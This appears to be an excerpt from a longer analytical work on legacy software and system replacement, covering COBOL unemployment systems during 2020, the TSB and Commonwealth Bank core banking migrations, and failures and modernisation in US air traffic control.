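Websites crashed and telephone lines jammed. Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously* reports that New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked for volunteers who knew COBOL and complained of systems more than 40 years old. In Wisconsin, where the benefit system had grown to some 8.6 million lines of code over 50 years, officials were still working through March's claims in June. Gelman and colleagues found that people waiting for benefits cut their spending by about half of the income they had lost.

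Newspapers blamed COBOL for much of this. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete 2026), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, tests that claim by comparing the 28 states that used COBOL with the 22 that had moved to something newer.

### What Navarrete measured

The main outcome is spending on credit and debit cards. For each state and day, Navarrete uses a figure that compares spending with the same time in 2019 and then with that January:

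(spending now ÷ spending a year ago) ÷ (January 2020 ÷ January 2019) − 1

Suppose a state's residents spent $90 million in a week of June 2020 and $100 million in the same week of 2019. The first ratio is 0.90. If their January spending was 4% higher in 2020 than in 2019, the second ratio is 1.04. The result is 0.90 ÷ 1.04 − 1, a fall of about 13%. Dividing by the previous year's spending adjusts for seasonal patterns, and dividing by the January ratio adjusts for growth that was already under way.

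The next step is to estimate how much further spending fell in COBOL states than in other states after 13 March 2020, when the president declared an emergency. The method removes permanent differences between states and daily changes common to all states. If spending fell 10% in COBOL states and 7% in the others, the estimate would be 3 percentage points.

The actual gap was 4.1 points. But COBOL states leaned more Democratic, and their residents were more cautious about the virus and stayed at home more, which would have reduced spending regardless of the unemployment office's software. Navarrete therefore adjusts for each state's Republican vote share in 2016, which reduces the gap to 2.8 points, his preferred estimate. Further adjustments for infections, poverty, education and other factors reduce it to 2.6, and adding the unemployment rate reduces it to 2.4. The gap was widest in the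 eleventh week, at 4.4 points, and had not closed by the end of the year.

Navarrete also measures delays by the share of first payments that arrived more than 70 days after the claim. After the emergency began, this share rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states, again controlling for the vote. With other controls, the difference is as large as 4.0 points. He considers these figures underestimates because they leave out the time people spent trying to file, which was very difficult in many places.

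Some of the detail supports the spending estimate. The richest quarter of residents, who were least likely to lose their jobs, show no clear effect, while the second and third quarters show falls of 3.2 and 2.7 points. If general caution explained the result, the rich would probably have cut back too. But there is no strong result for the poorest quarter, who presumably needed the money most. Navarrete suggests that they may have been more persistent in claiming, and the estimates for that group are also imprecise.

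The size of the estimated effect is harder to accept. Navarrete cites an estimate by Ganong and colleagues that the entire $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7%. Cards account for about half of consumer spending, so a 2.8-point fall in card spending would lower total spending by about 1.4%, even if other spending didn't change. If old software caused all of that fall, it reduced spending in COBOL states by around half as much as the whole supplement added. Yet the measured difference in long delays is only a few claims in every hundred. People who gave up on claiming could explain part of this gap, as could the knock-on effects on shops and their staff, but Navarrete finds only suggestive evidence that more people gave up. Some of the 2.8 points probably reflects differences between the states that the vote share doesn't capture.

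He does not attribute the whole difference to COBOL itself. He uses it as a proxy for old systems in general, which may also have had confusing websites or no mobile version.

### States with newer systems failed too

From January 2019 until the pandemic, fewer than 2.5% of first unemployment payments each month took more than 70 days, both in states with COBOL systems and in states with newer ones. In each of the last six months of 2020, over 15% did in both groups. Claimants in states with newer systems were thus at least six times as likely to wait that long as before the pandemic. The extra 2 to 4 percentage points in COBOL states look small compared with this increase.

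Florida, the best-known case, had replaced its old system in 2013, and Navarrete counts it among the states without COBOL. But the new system could not handle the load in spring 2020, when the website crashed so often that the state handed out paper application forms.

Before the pandemic, states that used COBOL had slightly fewer long delays than other states. An official reviewing such a system in 2019 would have found that it worked and had little reason to risk a migration. The disadvantage of keeping it appeared only when the load and the rules changed at the same time.

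Navarrete estimates that cost at $40 billion or more in lost output from April to July 2020. He compares it with Wisconsin's contract to modernise its system, worth up to $16.5 million. At that price, modernising the systems of all 28 states would cost less than $500 million. The decision was harder than these figures suggest, because contracts overrun and new systems can fail, as Florida's did. But even if only a quarter of the $40 billion was due to old systems, and such a crisis comes once in 50 years, the expected loss would be $200 million a year, or $2 billion over a decade, about four times the price of the migrations. States may have kept their old systems anyway because the loss falls on claimants and local businesses, while the agency pays for the migration.

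### Why the IRS paid faster

The CARES Act also gave most adults a payment of up to $1,200, and Congress assigned the IRS to send it. The first deposits arrived about two weeks after the law was signed, and by early June the agency had sent about 159 million payments. It used tax accounts in a master file older than many of the state systems that were failing, so the age of the code can't fully explain the states' problems.

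The two jobs were very different, however. The IRS already had most people's incomes and dependants, and often their bank account numbers, from their last tax returns, so it could calculate the payments without asking them anything. An unemployment office has to establish that each claimant worked in a covered job, and for how long. When its program rejects a claim, a person has to look at it, so faster software would have helped only a little with rejected claims. Wisconsin rejected over 250,000 claims in 2020, up from 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and the unit that dealt with them grew from 16 people to 140.

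The load was also less of a shock to the IRS than to the states, where claims rose roughly twentyfold. In the 2026 season, about 65% of the 139 million returns led to refunds, or about 90 million payments in one spring. If 2020 was similar, the stimulus required fewer than twice as many payments as a normal refund season.

Practice may also have mattered. The IRS updates its tax programs every year by a fixed deadline, so in March 2020 it had staff who had recently done this work and procedures for testing the changes. The states had less experience with it. In the previous recession, Congress added a flat $25 a week to benefits but did not open the system to a new class of workers. Navarrete found that COBOL caused no visible trouble in ordinary times, which would make sense if the old code became a problem only when states had to change it quickly. Heavy load could explain the finding equally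 well. Comparing states that had often changed their benefit rules with states that seldom had would help separate the two explanations, but his study does not do this.

Staffing and money matter in both cases, but their effects take longer to show. New Jersey needed COBOL programmers in April 2020 because it had not kept enough of them beforehand. The IRS got through 2026 with a third fewer technology staff partly because earlier employees had finished converting the most complex programs the previous summer. The difference in the task and the size of the surge seem to explain most of the gap between the IRS and the states, and practice probably comes next. Old code made things worse, but less than the 2020 headlines implied.

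### A lasting service with changing rules

The master file has stayed in use through many versions of the tax code. Income tax collection has continued throughout, but the rates, credits and deductions that the program applied in 1970 have long since changed. The IRS may destroy the master file's data 30 years after the year in which it processed them, so the system is about twice as old as the oldest records the IRS has to keep.

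The master file is weak evidence that old software keeps old rules in force. It has lasted because programmers can change what it does, and Congress would have made the IRS replace it long ago if they could not. In 2020, for example, the government used this tax collection system to send people money. Programmers' access would be a problem for someone who wanted a particular tax rule to last for centuries, since a programmer who can update a rule can also remove it.

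Congress was still able to change the rules for unemployment benefits, but old code led it to choose a change that was easy to program. When Congress was drafting the CARES Act, many policymakers would have preferred to replace a larger share of each worker's lost wages. According to an adviser to the Speaker of the House, whom Navarrete consulted, they knew that reprogramming the state systems for this would take too long, so they chose a flat $600 a week. Suppose a woman had earned $800 a week and her state paid half of that in benefits. Replacing her full wage would have required a supplement of $400 for her and a different amount for nearly everyone else. The flat sum gave her $1,000 a week, a quarter more than her job had paid. Most recipients also got more than they had earned.

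## Replacing a bank's core system: TSB and Commonwealth Bank

When a state's unemployment software fails, claimants bear most of the loss. A bank whose migration fails has to compensate its customers and may lose some of them, so it has more reason than a state to weigh the risk properly. TSB, a British bank, moved most of its operations to a new system over one weekend in April 2018, and for days many customers could not access their money. Commonwealth Bank of Australia took about five years to complete a similar migration and spent nearly twice its original budget. The new system worked, and the bank replaced it in 2025.

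### What a core banking system does

A core banking system keeps the record of what a bank owes each customer and what each customer owes the bank. When a customer with £500 in her account pays £40 for groceries, the system checks that she has the money and reduces her balance to £460. It also charges fees and calculates interest, such as £1 a day on savings of £10,000 at 3.65% a year.

Nearly everything else in the bank depends on this record. The phone app displays it, a cash machine checks it before paying out, and accountants add up the balances to find out how much the bank owes. A diagram in Commonwealth Bank's *Core Banking Modernisation* (2011) shows deposits, loans, interest rates, fees and payments, with links to separate systems for branches, internet banking, business customers, cards and statements. Different teams wrote those systems in different decades, and any of them may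 go wrong if the core updates balances at a different time of day.

### TSB's plan

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer platform, for about £200 million a year, according to The Register (2019). It could stay until July 2024 or leave early, either by migrating to a different platform or through a "carve-out", in which another company would run a copy of Lloyds' platform for it. Outside advisers recommended the carve-out in December 2014, and TSB's board agreed, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022).

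The Spanish bank Sabadell then bought TSB. Sabadell had already moved seven banks onto its own platform, Proteo, and predicted that moving TSB would save £160 million a year. TSB also had reason to stop renting its system from Lloyds, since the arrangement let a competitor control how quickly TSB could change its products and what the changes cost. But Proteo had never run a British bank. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, had to build a new version in new data centres, with the help of 85 other companies. SABIS had no experience of managing many British suppliers.

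The managers set the move for November 2017 and planned backwards from that date. TSB later acknowledged that they had based the date on very little information. On 20 September 2017, with the work far behind, TSB decided to draw up a new plan. Nine days later, before finishing it, the bank announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. The new plan slipped as well. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), the team kept close to its dates by running tests in parallel that it had meant to run in sequence, and by postponing some features until after the move.

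TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines and its fast payments system, then moved nearly all the customer data in one weekend. It thought that moving customers in groups would cost more, stop them from seeing all their accounts in one place, and meet resistance from Lloyds. Once the data had moved, TSB had very little time before the Lloyds side of the platform shut down, so going back was practically impossible.

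### What the tests missed

The new platform had two data centres that shared the work, so if one failed the other could carry on. TSB had planned to test the app and website on both at once. In the weeks before the move, SABIS proposed testing only one, partly because a full test might disrupt services that were already live. TSB's technology staff agreed informally and did not refer the decision to senior managers. The final test report presented the change as reassuring, because one centre had half the capacity and so the live system ought to perform better than the test.

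That would have been a reasonable inference if the two centres had been identical, as they were supposed to be, but TSB (2019) later found that parts of them had inconsistent settings. The mismatch cut off customers' sessions on the app and website, and the Financial Conduct Authority thinks a test of both centres together would probably have revealed it. Duplicate equipment only protects a service if somebody checks that the duplicates match and work together, and nobody at TSB did this.

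TSB's board hired the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm's 262-page report concluded that neither the platform nor SABIS was ready, that the board had never seen a full set of alternatives to a single-weekend move, and that the live trials were too small to expose the problems, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*. Tech Monitor reports that the lawyers also objected to TSB's count of the remaining defects, which left out several major categories. The board disputed parts of the report, blaming much of the disruption on the mismatched data centres and saying that the evidence it had at the time indicated that the bank was ready. Both accounts can be true, because the board did get reassuring evidence, including a 972-page memo, but the people who wrote it had not tested the system that customers would use.

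### What customers met

TSB opened the new system on the evening of Sunday 22 April. About 40 people soon reported that they could see someone else's finances, usually a relative's, and at 7pm TSB shut the app and website until two in the morning. On Monday only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. On the app, 65–80% of people could log in, but 48% of the payments they tried to make failed. Callers who reached the telephone queue waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. People went to the branches, where card readers and printers had also failed.

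The website and app were almost unusable until Thursday. Long telephone waits lasted into June, and TSB did not return to normal running until 10 December, 232 days after the switch. Fraudsters took advantage of the confusion, and their attacks peaked at 70 times the normal level.

TSB says, however, that every account transferred correct to the penny, and the underlying payment systems worked too. The bank still owed its customers what it had owed them on Friday. Of the four things that can last separately, the stored copy and the rule survived the weekend, but the service broke down because people couldn't reach their accounts.

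TSB's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018* (2019) puts the cost of the disruption at £330.2 million. TSB spent £125.2 million of this on compensating customers and correcting their accounts, and £122.4 million on extra staff and advisers. Fraud and operational losses came to £49.1 million, and TSB gave up £33.5 million in income, mostly by waiving fees and interest. It recovered £153 million of the total that year. In December 2022 the two regulators fined it a further £48.65 million for failures that included poor planning and weak oversight of SABIS. According to the Bank of England, the fines would have been £69.5 million without a discount for settling.

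Surprisingly few customers left TSB. About 80,000 of its roughly 3.8 million current account customers switched their accounts away in 2018, compared with 50,000 the year before. Changing banks means redirecting salaries and bills, and most people evidently preferred to wait. A service can therefore keep most of its users through a very bad failure, at least when the failure is temporary.

### Commonwealth Bank's slower replacement

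Commonwealth Bank announced its project in April 2008, after two years of research. It planned to remove systems that had supported it for over 45 years, at a cost of A$580 million over four years (Commonwealth Bank, 2008). The bank's investor briefing, *Core Banking Modernisation* (2008), included a chart showing that such systems usually lose vendor support and skilled staff as they age.

Commonwealth Bank chose software from the German company SAP and hired the consultancy Accenture, but its own technology division led the work, as CIO's *Commonwealth Bank overhaul taps SAP and Accenture* reports. The bank kept the screens that branch staff and internet customers already used and later connected them to the new core.

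Commonwealth Bank moved accounts to its new core system one product at a time. It began with a new type of account for people saving for a first home, which had no old records to convert. It then moved customer records, term deposits and everyday accounts, and left business accounts and loans until later. By March 2011 about 11 million accounts were on the new core. A mistake in the early stages would have affected one product while the old core continued to run the rest.

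Before moving the accounts, staff cleaned up more than 500,000 of them and cut the number of retail products from 16 to 9. This reduced the work, because the new system didn't need rules for discontinued products. It also shows how a migration can end a rule that the old system would have kept applying. Anyone who wanted a rule to last would have to worry about every replacement of the system that applies it, because dropping an awkward rule saves the most work then.

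The budget rose by A$150 million in 2009, when the bank added two subsidiaries. The bank later raised it to A$1.1 billion and extended the deadline by a year, according to Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket*. Executives told investors that their biggest problem was the old system, with its 40 years of changes and undocumented programs. The bank declared the project complete in October 2012, although it still had to move commercial lending the following March (iTnews' *CommBank IT services expenses rise to $627m*). By then some 1,500 people had worked on the project and 14 million accounts had moved, according to iStart's *CommBank claims legacy leapfrog, sets sights on mobile* (2013).

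Customers could now see transactions immediately instead of the next business day. The most severe outages fell from 66 in 2006 to four in the financial year under way in March 2011, according to iTnews' *CBA unfazed by non-exclusive core banking deal*. Replacing the core system of this large bank did not make it less reliable, though the new system can't explain the whole drop in outages, because the bank was only halfway through the migration and had reorganised its technology division in the meantime.

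The new core then aged much faster than the old one had. In late September 2025 Commonwealth Bank moved to a later SAP product that runs on Amazon's cloud. iTnews' *CBA modernises its banking core* reports that the version it left had been "superseded" and that leaving it reduced the bank's reliance on legacy skills. The bank's own account, *Align, focus and believe* (2026), says the work took 18 months and that the core, which handles 40% of payments in the Australian economy, was fully offline for only three hours.

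The original core lasted over 45 years and its successor about 16. Two figures can't establish a trend, but they suggest that buying a standard product changes why a core has to be replaced. A bank can keep a core it wrote itself until nobody understands it, but if it buys one, it also has to follow the vendor's timetable. The next move may be easier, though, because the vendor has other customers making the same one.

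### Putting numbers into the replacement formula

These cases give realistic values for most of the replacement formula, in which an owner should migrate if the savings, S × T, exceed C + q × L. For TSB, Sabadell forecast savings of £160 million a year (S). TSB could have rented from Lloyds for about six more years (T), so the savings at stake were roughly £960 million. The migration cost £417 million in 2018 (C), and the disruption and fines cost £379 million (L), about nine-tenths of C.

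| What goes wrong | Loss (L) | Migrating still pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption like TSB's, after which the new system works | £379 million | Any value |
| TSB abandons the project and gets none of the savings | £960 million | 57% |
| The bank collapses | About £2,960 million | 18% |

The last row adds TSB's shareholders' equity at the end of 2017, £2.0 billion, to the lost savings. Such a loss was plausible. The board's minutes from 2015 record a fear that TSB would give up the carve-out and then find the migration unworkable, which would leave the bank with no computer platform.

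By this arithmetic, TSB was right to leave Lloyds even if it had known the disruption was coming, provided the forecast savings were real. Lloyds made leaving cheaper still by paying TSB £318 million towards the separation. But the calculation leaves out customers' lost time and worry, and it doesn't justify moving in April. Three more months on Lloyds' platform would have postponed about £40 million of savings. Using those months for further testing would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a £379 million disaster by 11 percentage points, or somewhat more after counting the project team's wages.

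Commonwealth Bank's experience is more informative about C. At the original price, the new core had to bring in A$58 million a year to pay for itself over a decade. At the final price, it had to bring in A$110 million a year. A 20% chance of a failure costing nine-tenths of C, as at TSB, would raise that to about A$130 million. In this example, the overrun adds more to the required annual amount than the risk of failure does.

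Neither case shows what q is. Commonwealth Bank's chief information officer said in 2011 that there were many examples around the world of failed core replacements, but gave no count. Public cases are also a poor sample, because a failure that locks out millions of people leads to an inquiry, while a bank can quietly abandon a project before any customer notices.

### Ways to lower the risk

A bank can run its old and new cores in parallel for a while, sending each day's transactions through both and comparing the balances. The IRS tested its converted programs similarly. Like the IRS, the bank has to make every rule change in both systems. Only one core can send out real payments, or customers would pay their bills twice. Comparing balances would not have caught TSB's problems, because its balances were correct.

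Rehearsals have a similar limit. TSB carried out nine successful dress rehearsals, and Commonwealth Bank carried out only five before its 2025 switch. TSB practised moving the data, which went perfectly on the day, but its rehearsals did not test whether five million customers could use the new system.

Moving customers in groups does test this. IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, described an earlier project in which a bank opened its new core to staff, then to selected customers, and later to everyone. By 2pm on TSB's first Monday, 69,000 people had phoned. If TSB had moved 1% of its customers first and they had called at the same rate, it would have had about 700 calls to answer. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so each group has to be larger than the last.

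The drawback of a phased move is that the bank has to run on two cores for a long time. If a customer's savings have moved and his mortgage has not, the app has to read from both cores to show him his accounts, and a transfer between them has to go through temporary software that programmers will later discard. Commonwealth Bank could accept this for years because it owned both systems, but TSB was renting its old one from a competitor.

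Banks can also keep the old core and "wrap" it in a new interface. The interface translates each request from the app into the format the old code expects, then translates the answer back. New products can then use the modern interface without anyone changing the core.

Wrapping can make a later replacement easier, because the bank can swap the core without rewriting the app. But it can also remove the reason for replacing the core. Suppose a new core would be worth £50 million a year to a bank, £30 million from better apps and £20 million from cheaper upkeep. That is £500 million over ten years, so the bank should migrate if it expects migration to cost £350 million. But if it first spends £60 million on a wrapper that delivers all the benefits of the better apps, a new core would add only £200 million. Even if the wrapper had cut the expected cost of migrating to £250 million, the bank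 would keep the old core, which still needs the same scarce programmers.

A new interface can make an old core system pleasant to use, but it can't hide all of the core's faults. By 2008 Commonwealth Bank had good systems for its staff and internet customers, but they relied on a core that did much of its work overnight. Executives described that core as the main obstacle to better service. An interface can't easily give customers an up-to-date balance that the core hasn't calculated yet.

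### What causes bank outages

In early 2025 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee made nine banks and building societies disclose their recent IT failures, according to the BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages*. They had suffered at least 158 incidents since January 2023, lasting at least 803 hours in total, or about five hours each on average. FIN.'s *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years* (2025) reports that the count excludes two large incidents in early 2025. In one of them, 56% of online payments at Barclays failed.

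The banks most often blamed their outages on problems at outside suppliers and on planned upgrades or changes to their own systems, according to ICAEW, the English accountants' institute. They cited hardware faults, coding errors, human mistakes and lack of capacity less often. At first glance, changing a system seems to cause more outages than leaving it alone.

"Old system" was not among these causes, but age may have contributed to some of the failures attributed to them. Suppose two banks each make 1,000 changes a year, and two changes cause an outage at the bank with tidy code while ten do at the bank with tangled code. Both banks would report all of their outages as failed changes, although eight of the twelve would not have happened if both had tidy code. To separate the two effects, the committee would need to know how many changes each bank made and how old the systems were.

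A bank can't avoid these outages by leaving its systems unchanged, because it has to fix security flaws and follow new laws, and it can't stop its suppliers from changing their own systems.

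## US air traffic control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, can't shut its systems for a weekend, as TSB did to move its customers. Planes are in the air at every hour, so technicians have to replace the equipment while controllers are using it. The FAA has been trying to do so since the early 1980s, and much of the old equipment is still running.

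### What a flight depends on

Before a flight from Newark to Chicago, the pilot reads the official notices for the route, which report problems such as a closed runway or a broken navigation beacon. A controller in the airport tower clears the plane for take-off. Controllers at a terminal facility, which handles the busy airspace around airports, guide the plane as it climbs away and then hand it to one of the 22 en route centres that direct planes at high altitude.

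Only the tower controller can see the plane through a window. Other controllers watch a screen on which a computer combines radar readings with the flight plan. The radar and the radio antenna may both be far from the building, so telecommunications lines must carry the radar data in and the controller's voice out.

Some of the copper in those lines dates from the 1960s. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024), the beacons that locate planes between airports are 20 years old on average, and the FAA can no longer get replacement antennas for them. The FAA also has about 1,257 instrument landing systems, which guide planes on their final approach. Most are over 25 years old, and the manufacturer of the most common equipment no longer supports it.

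### The FAA's verdict on its own equipment

In 2023 the FAA assessed how well it could sustain all 138 of its air traffic control systems. It rated 51 (37%) unsustainable and another 54 (39%) potentially unsustainable. Of these 105 systems, 58 are critical to the safety and efficiency of US airspace.

The worst rating, "unsustainable", goes to systems with a serious shortage of spares, too little money for upkeep and little or none for newer technology. A system with that rating is not necessarily close to breaking down, or even old, and one was only two years old. But the FAA had put 73 of the 105 systems into service more than 20 years earlier, including six that were over 60 years old.

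The FAA had trouble finding people with the skills to maintain 62 of the systems and finding parts for 61. Eleven systems no longer did what the FAA needed. For one system, most of the experienced staff had retired and the few who remained were at or near retirement age. For another, the manufacturer had stopped making the equipment, and technicians were taking spares apart to reuse the components.

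The FAA relies on Congress for money, so it stands to gain from a gloomy assessment. Of the 105 systems, 31 had none of these problems with parts, skills or performance, so their poor ratings presumably reflect budgets. But the shortages look real, because members of the technicians' union named obsolescence and missing parts as the biggest problem in an early 2024 survey.

The FAA had 64 projects under way to modernise 90 of the 105 systems, with completion dates as late as 2038. About two-thirds of the projects would only refresh, extend or maintain the existing equipment. GAO identified 17 critical systems as especially worrying. Projects to modernise 13 of them were due to finish between 2030 and 2035, and the other four had no project. The oldest system was 50 years old and would be about 57 by the planned completion date. FAA officials said they had enough backups to avoid a catastrophe.

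### The Advanced Automation System

The FAA published its first comprehensive modernisation plan in 1982, expecting to spend about $10 billion and to have the full benefits by the late 1990s. The centrepiece was the Advanced Automation System, which would replace the computers, software and workstations in towers, terminal facilities and en route centres, and add new functions to cope with growing traffic. IBM won the main contract in 1988, when the FAA expected the system to cost $4.8 billion. By early 1994 the estimate had risen to as much as $7 billion and key parts were up to eight years late, and the FAA broke up the programme that June.

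The Department of Transportation's inspector general blamed overambitious plans, poor oversight of the software work and an FAA that couldn't decide what it wanted (*Advance Automation System*, 1998). The FAA struggled, for example, to choose a colour for the monitors. The FAA and its contractors modified the contract over 300 times in six years.

The FAA also required key systems to work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of downtime a year. IBM tried to meet this target with a very complicated design, and by 1994 its programmers were having to rewrite every line of the main segment once, on average. For the simpler systems that followed, the FAA accepted five minutes of downtime a year, a hundred times as much.

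| Part of the system | Spent on main contract | Salvaged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment linking en route centres to radars and other outside systems | $95 million | $95 million | IBM finished it |
| En route workstations | $806 million | $337 million | The FAA simplified it and carried on |
| Terminal systems | $397 million | $21 million | The FAA cancelled it and later hired Raytheon |
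| Tower systems | $96 million | $4 million | The FAA gave it up as too expensive |
| New central computers for en route centres | $29 million | Nothing | The FAA cancelled it |

The FAA spent about $2.6 billion, including design work, support contracts and other costs. The auditors thought it had lost $1.5 billion of this, and they counted the other $1.1 billion as salvaged. About a third of the salvaged amount was spending on the en route centres. Much of the rest of that amount is guesswork, because nobody had kept a detailed account, and for related projects officials assumed that 40–44% of the work had been useful.

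The FAA did better with a less ambitious project. STARS, Raytheon's replacement for the terminal segment, went into service, and Newark's controllers were using it in 2025. But in 2004 the agency launched another very ambitious program, NextGen, which it planned to use to move air traffic control from ground radar to satellite navigation and digital messages by 2025. The FAA had spent at least $14 billion on NextGen by 2022. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the program had delivered only about 16% of its expected benefits, according to Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*.

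### How a fault reached the backup

The FAA's system for distributing notices to pilots became unreliable late on 10 January 2023. Part of it ran on 30-year-old software, and it had three backup databases, one in Oklahoma City and two in Atlantic City. The agency's acting head told the Senate that technicians switched to a backup, but this didn't solve the problem (Nolen (2023), *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*). They worked through the night and seemed to have restored the system by early morning, but the data still had formatting errors, so they had to rebuild the databases.

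The FAA stopped all departures in the country at about 7:15am and lifted the order roughly two hours later. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights that day, and almost 10,000 others were late. The FAA couldn't vouch for the notices, so it upheld the safety rule by suspending departures. The fishing treaty's managers could similarly refuse all fuel permits whenever their database failed, if the fleet would tolerate it.

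Contractors had accidentally deleted files while trying to correct the synchronisation between the live database and a backup. Nolen does not trace step by step how the damage spread. In response, the FAA added a delay to the synchronisation so that bad data in one database could not affect a backup, which suggests that errors had previously been copied to the backup along with everything else.

The backup sites were more than a thousand miles apart, so no single fire could destroy all the copies. But synchronisation copies mistaken deletions as well as correct updates, so the copies can still fail together. Yearly repairs provided most of the protection in the treaty example, whereas here the damage came from a repair to the link between the copies.

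A longer delay in updating the backup gives technicians more time to catch a bad deletion, but it leaves the backup further out of date. Suppose the backup runs six hours behind. If technicians notice the deletion after four hours, the backup is still unaffected, but it lacks the last six hours of notices, including one about a runway that closed at dawn. If they notice after seven hours, the deletion has already reached the backup.

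The right delay for a backup depends on how often the data changes. The text of a treaty hardly ever changes, so an institution could keep copies that lag by years. Daily catch records change often, like the FAA's notices, so a year-old backup would be useless for deciding which boats may fish tomorrow. An institution could therefore protect its stored rule from bad edits much more easily than it could protect the information it needs to enforce that rule.

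The FAA also stopped letting anyone work on the database alone. By 2024 it had a separate contingency system for the notices, according to FedScoop's *After 2023 outage that paused flights nationwide, FAA now has backup system* (2024).

### Ninety seconds without radar

In July 2024 the FAA moved control of Newark's airspace from Long Island to a terminal facility in Philadelphia. The computers that processed Newark's radar data stayed on Long Island and sent the results to Philadelphia over telecommunications lines that included old copper wiring. According to The Air Current, over 400 facilities receive radar data from elsewhere, but few terminal facilities depend on a remote feed as their main one.

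On 28 April 2025 the main data line for Newark's air traffic controllers failed. The backup "did not kick in like it was designed to do", an FAA official told a Senate panel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025). For about 90 seconds, controllers could neither see planes on radar nor talk to them. The Transportation Department traced the failure to a burnt copper wire. On 9 May the main and backup systems both failed again for 90 seconds (Flying's *Duffy Requests Audit of FAA Handling of Newark Airspace*).

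Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a House committee that nobody had tested or "hardened" the lines when the FAA moved the controllers, and that there had also been outages in October and November 2024 (Claims Journal's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025)). He blamed the previous administration, which had made the move, but his own department had also had since January to act on the warning from those earlier outages.

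The Newark backup failed to take over, whereas the notice system's backup apparently inherited corrupted data. TSB had made a similar mistake when it relied on two data centres without testing them together. Age was only part of the problem at Newark. An old wire burnt out, but the failure mattered so much because of a dependence the FAA had created nine months earlier.

The FAA made the repairs quickly by its own standards. Within weeks it had installed fibre-optic lines at the three main New York airports and was testing them. It later connected New York to Philadelphia by two separate fibre routes and added a temporary satellite backup. It also began setting up a local hub so that Philadelphia would no longer need the feed from New York (FAA), and limited the number of flights at Newark.

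### The replacement programme that began in 2025

In May 2025, within weeks of the first Newark outage, Duffy announced a plan to replace the whole system. The plan included 4,600 new data connections and 618 radars, according to WHYY's *Software update keeps Newark airport radar online*. In July Congress provided $12.5 billion. The main items include $4.75 billion for telecommunications, $3 billion for radars and $1.9 billion for new en route centres, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

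In December the FAA gave Peraton a $1.5 billion contract to manage the work. Eight months later, officials were reportedly so frustrated with the company that they were considering reducing its role (Ryan 2026, *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor*).

GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (September 2026) describes two phases of the FAA's modernisation. The first includes communications, radar, weather and training systems, and the FAA aims to finish it by December 2028. The FAA now plans to modernise its voice radio systems nine years earlier than it had intended. The second phase would bring new automation software to track aircraft and manage traffic. The FAA expects this to cost about $10.2 billion, not counting buildings, but has set no date for starting or finishing it.

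By May 2026 the FAA reported that it had replaced 2,560 of its 5,170 copper lines. If the work began when the money arrived, the FAA has replaced about 250 lines a month and would finish in spring 2027 at that rate. But FAA officials could not show GAO the analysis behind their cost estimates, which leave out most of the cost of operating the new equipment. The first phase also has 11,389 separate project schedules and no master schedule to coordinate them, so crews may arrive at the same site with no plan to limit disruption to controllers.

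On 13 November 2026 an upgrade contributed to the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. L3Harris, which runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had been installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. That site and a radar site in Texas flooded the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

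Radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres, at times on both the main and backup lines. The FAA halted departures for nearly five hours. The about 3,500 planes already in the air all landed safely. Airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

The FAA at first attributed the failure to its old network, not to modernisation. L3Harris said that two types of router had been incompatible (Funk's *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026)). Testifying on 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford said the cause was the installation of a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line (AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026)). He also said that the problems began on 21 October, when a technician tried to install new equipment in El Dorado as part of the modernisation (NPR's *FAA head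 details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026)). These accounts are largely compatible, since the new equipment started the flood and the old network could not withstand it. But the FAA's first statement understated the upgrade's role.

L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. Even a very good record may not be enough to prevent another nationwide stop when so many installations remain. If each of the 2,610 copper lines left in May had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a stop during its replacement, the chance of at least one more would be 23%. Moving in small steps would have helped TSB, but it protects an owner only if a mistake at one site affects only that site.

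### What keeps the old equipment, and what removes it

Round-the-clock operation helps to entrench the old equipment. Nolen told senators that many users still relied on the legacy system, so the FAA couldn't simply switch it off and had to run it alongside newer technology. The agency could extend the newer services only as money allowed and as aircraft operators fitted the equipment to use them.

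Safety requirements seem to have contributed less to failed replacements than one might expect. The three-second limit made the Advanced Automation System much harder to build, but the FAA later decided it didn't need the limit. Auditors have mostly blamed the failures on bad estimates, weak oversight and changing requirements, which can ruin a software project in any industry.

Visible failures bring attention and money. The FAA rated its systems because of the 2023 outage, and Congress provided the $12.5 billion less than ten weeks after the first Newark outage, although in a huge bill that covered much else. After the November ground stop, Duffy nearly doubled his funding request to $50 billion, but several key lawmakers said Congress might not approve all of it.

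Failed replacements have the opposite effect. Senator Tammy Duckworth, who supports at least $20 billion more in funding, said that years of unsuccessful modernisation had made lawmakers wary (Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion*). Money alone may not be enough, since the FAA received most of what it asked for to build the Advanced Automation System.

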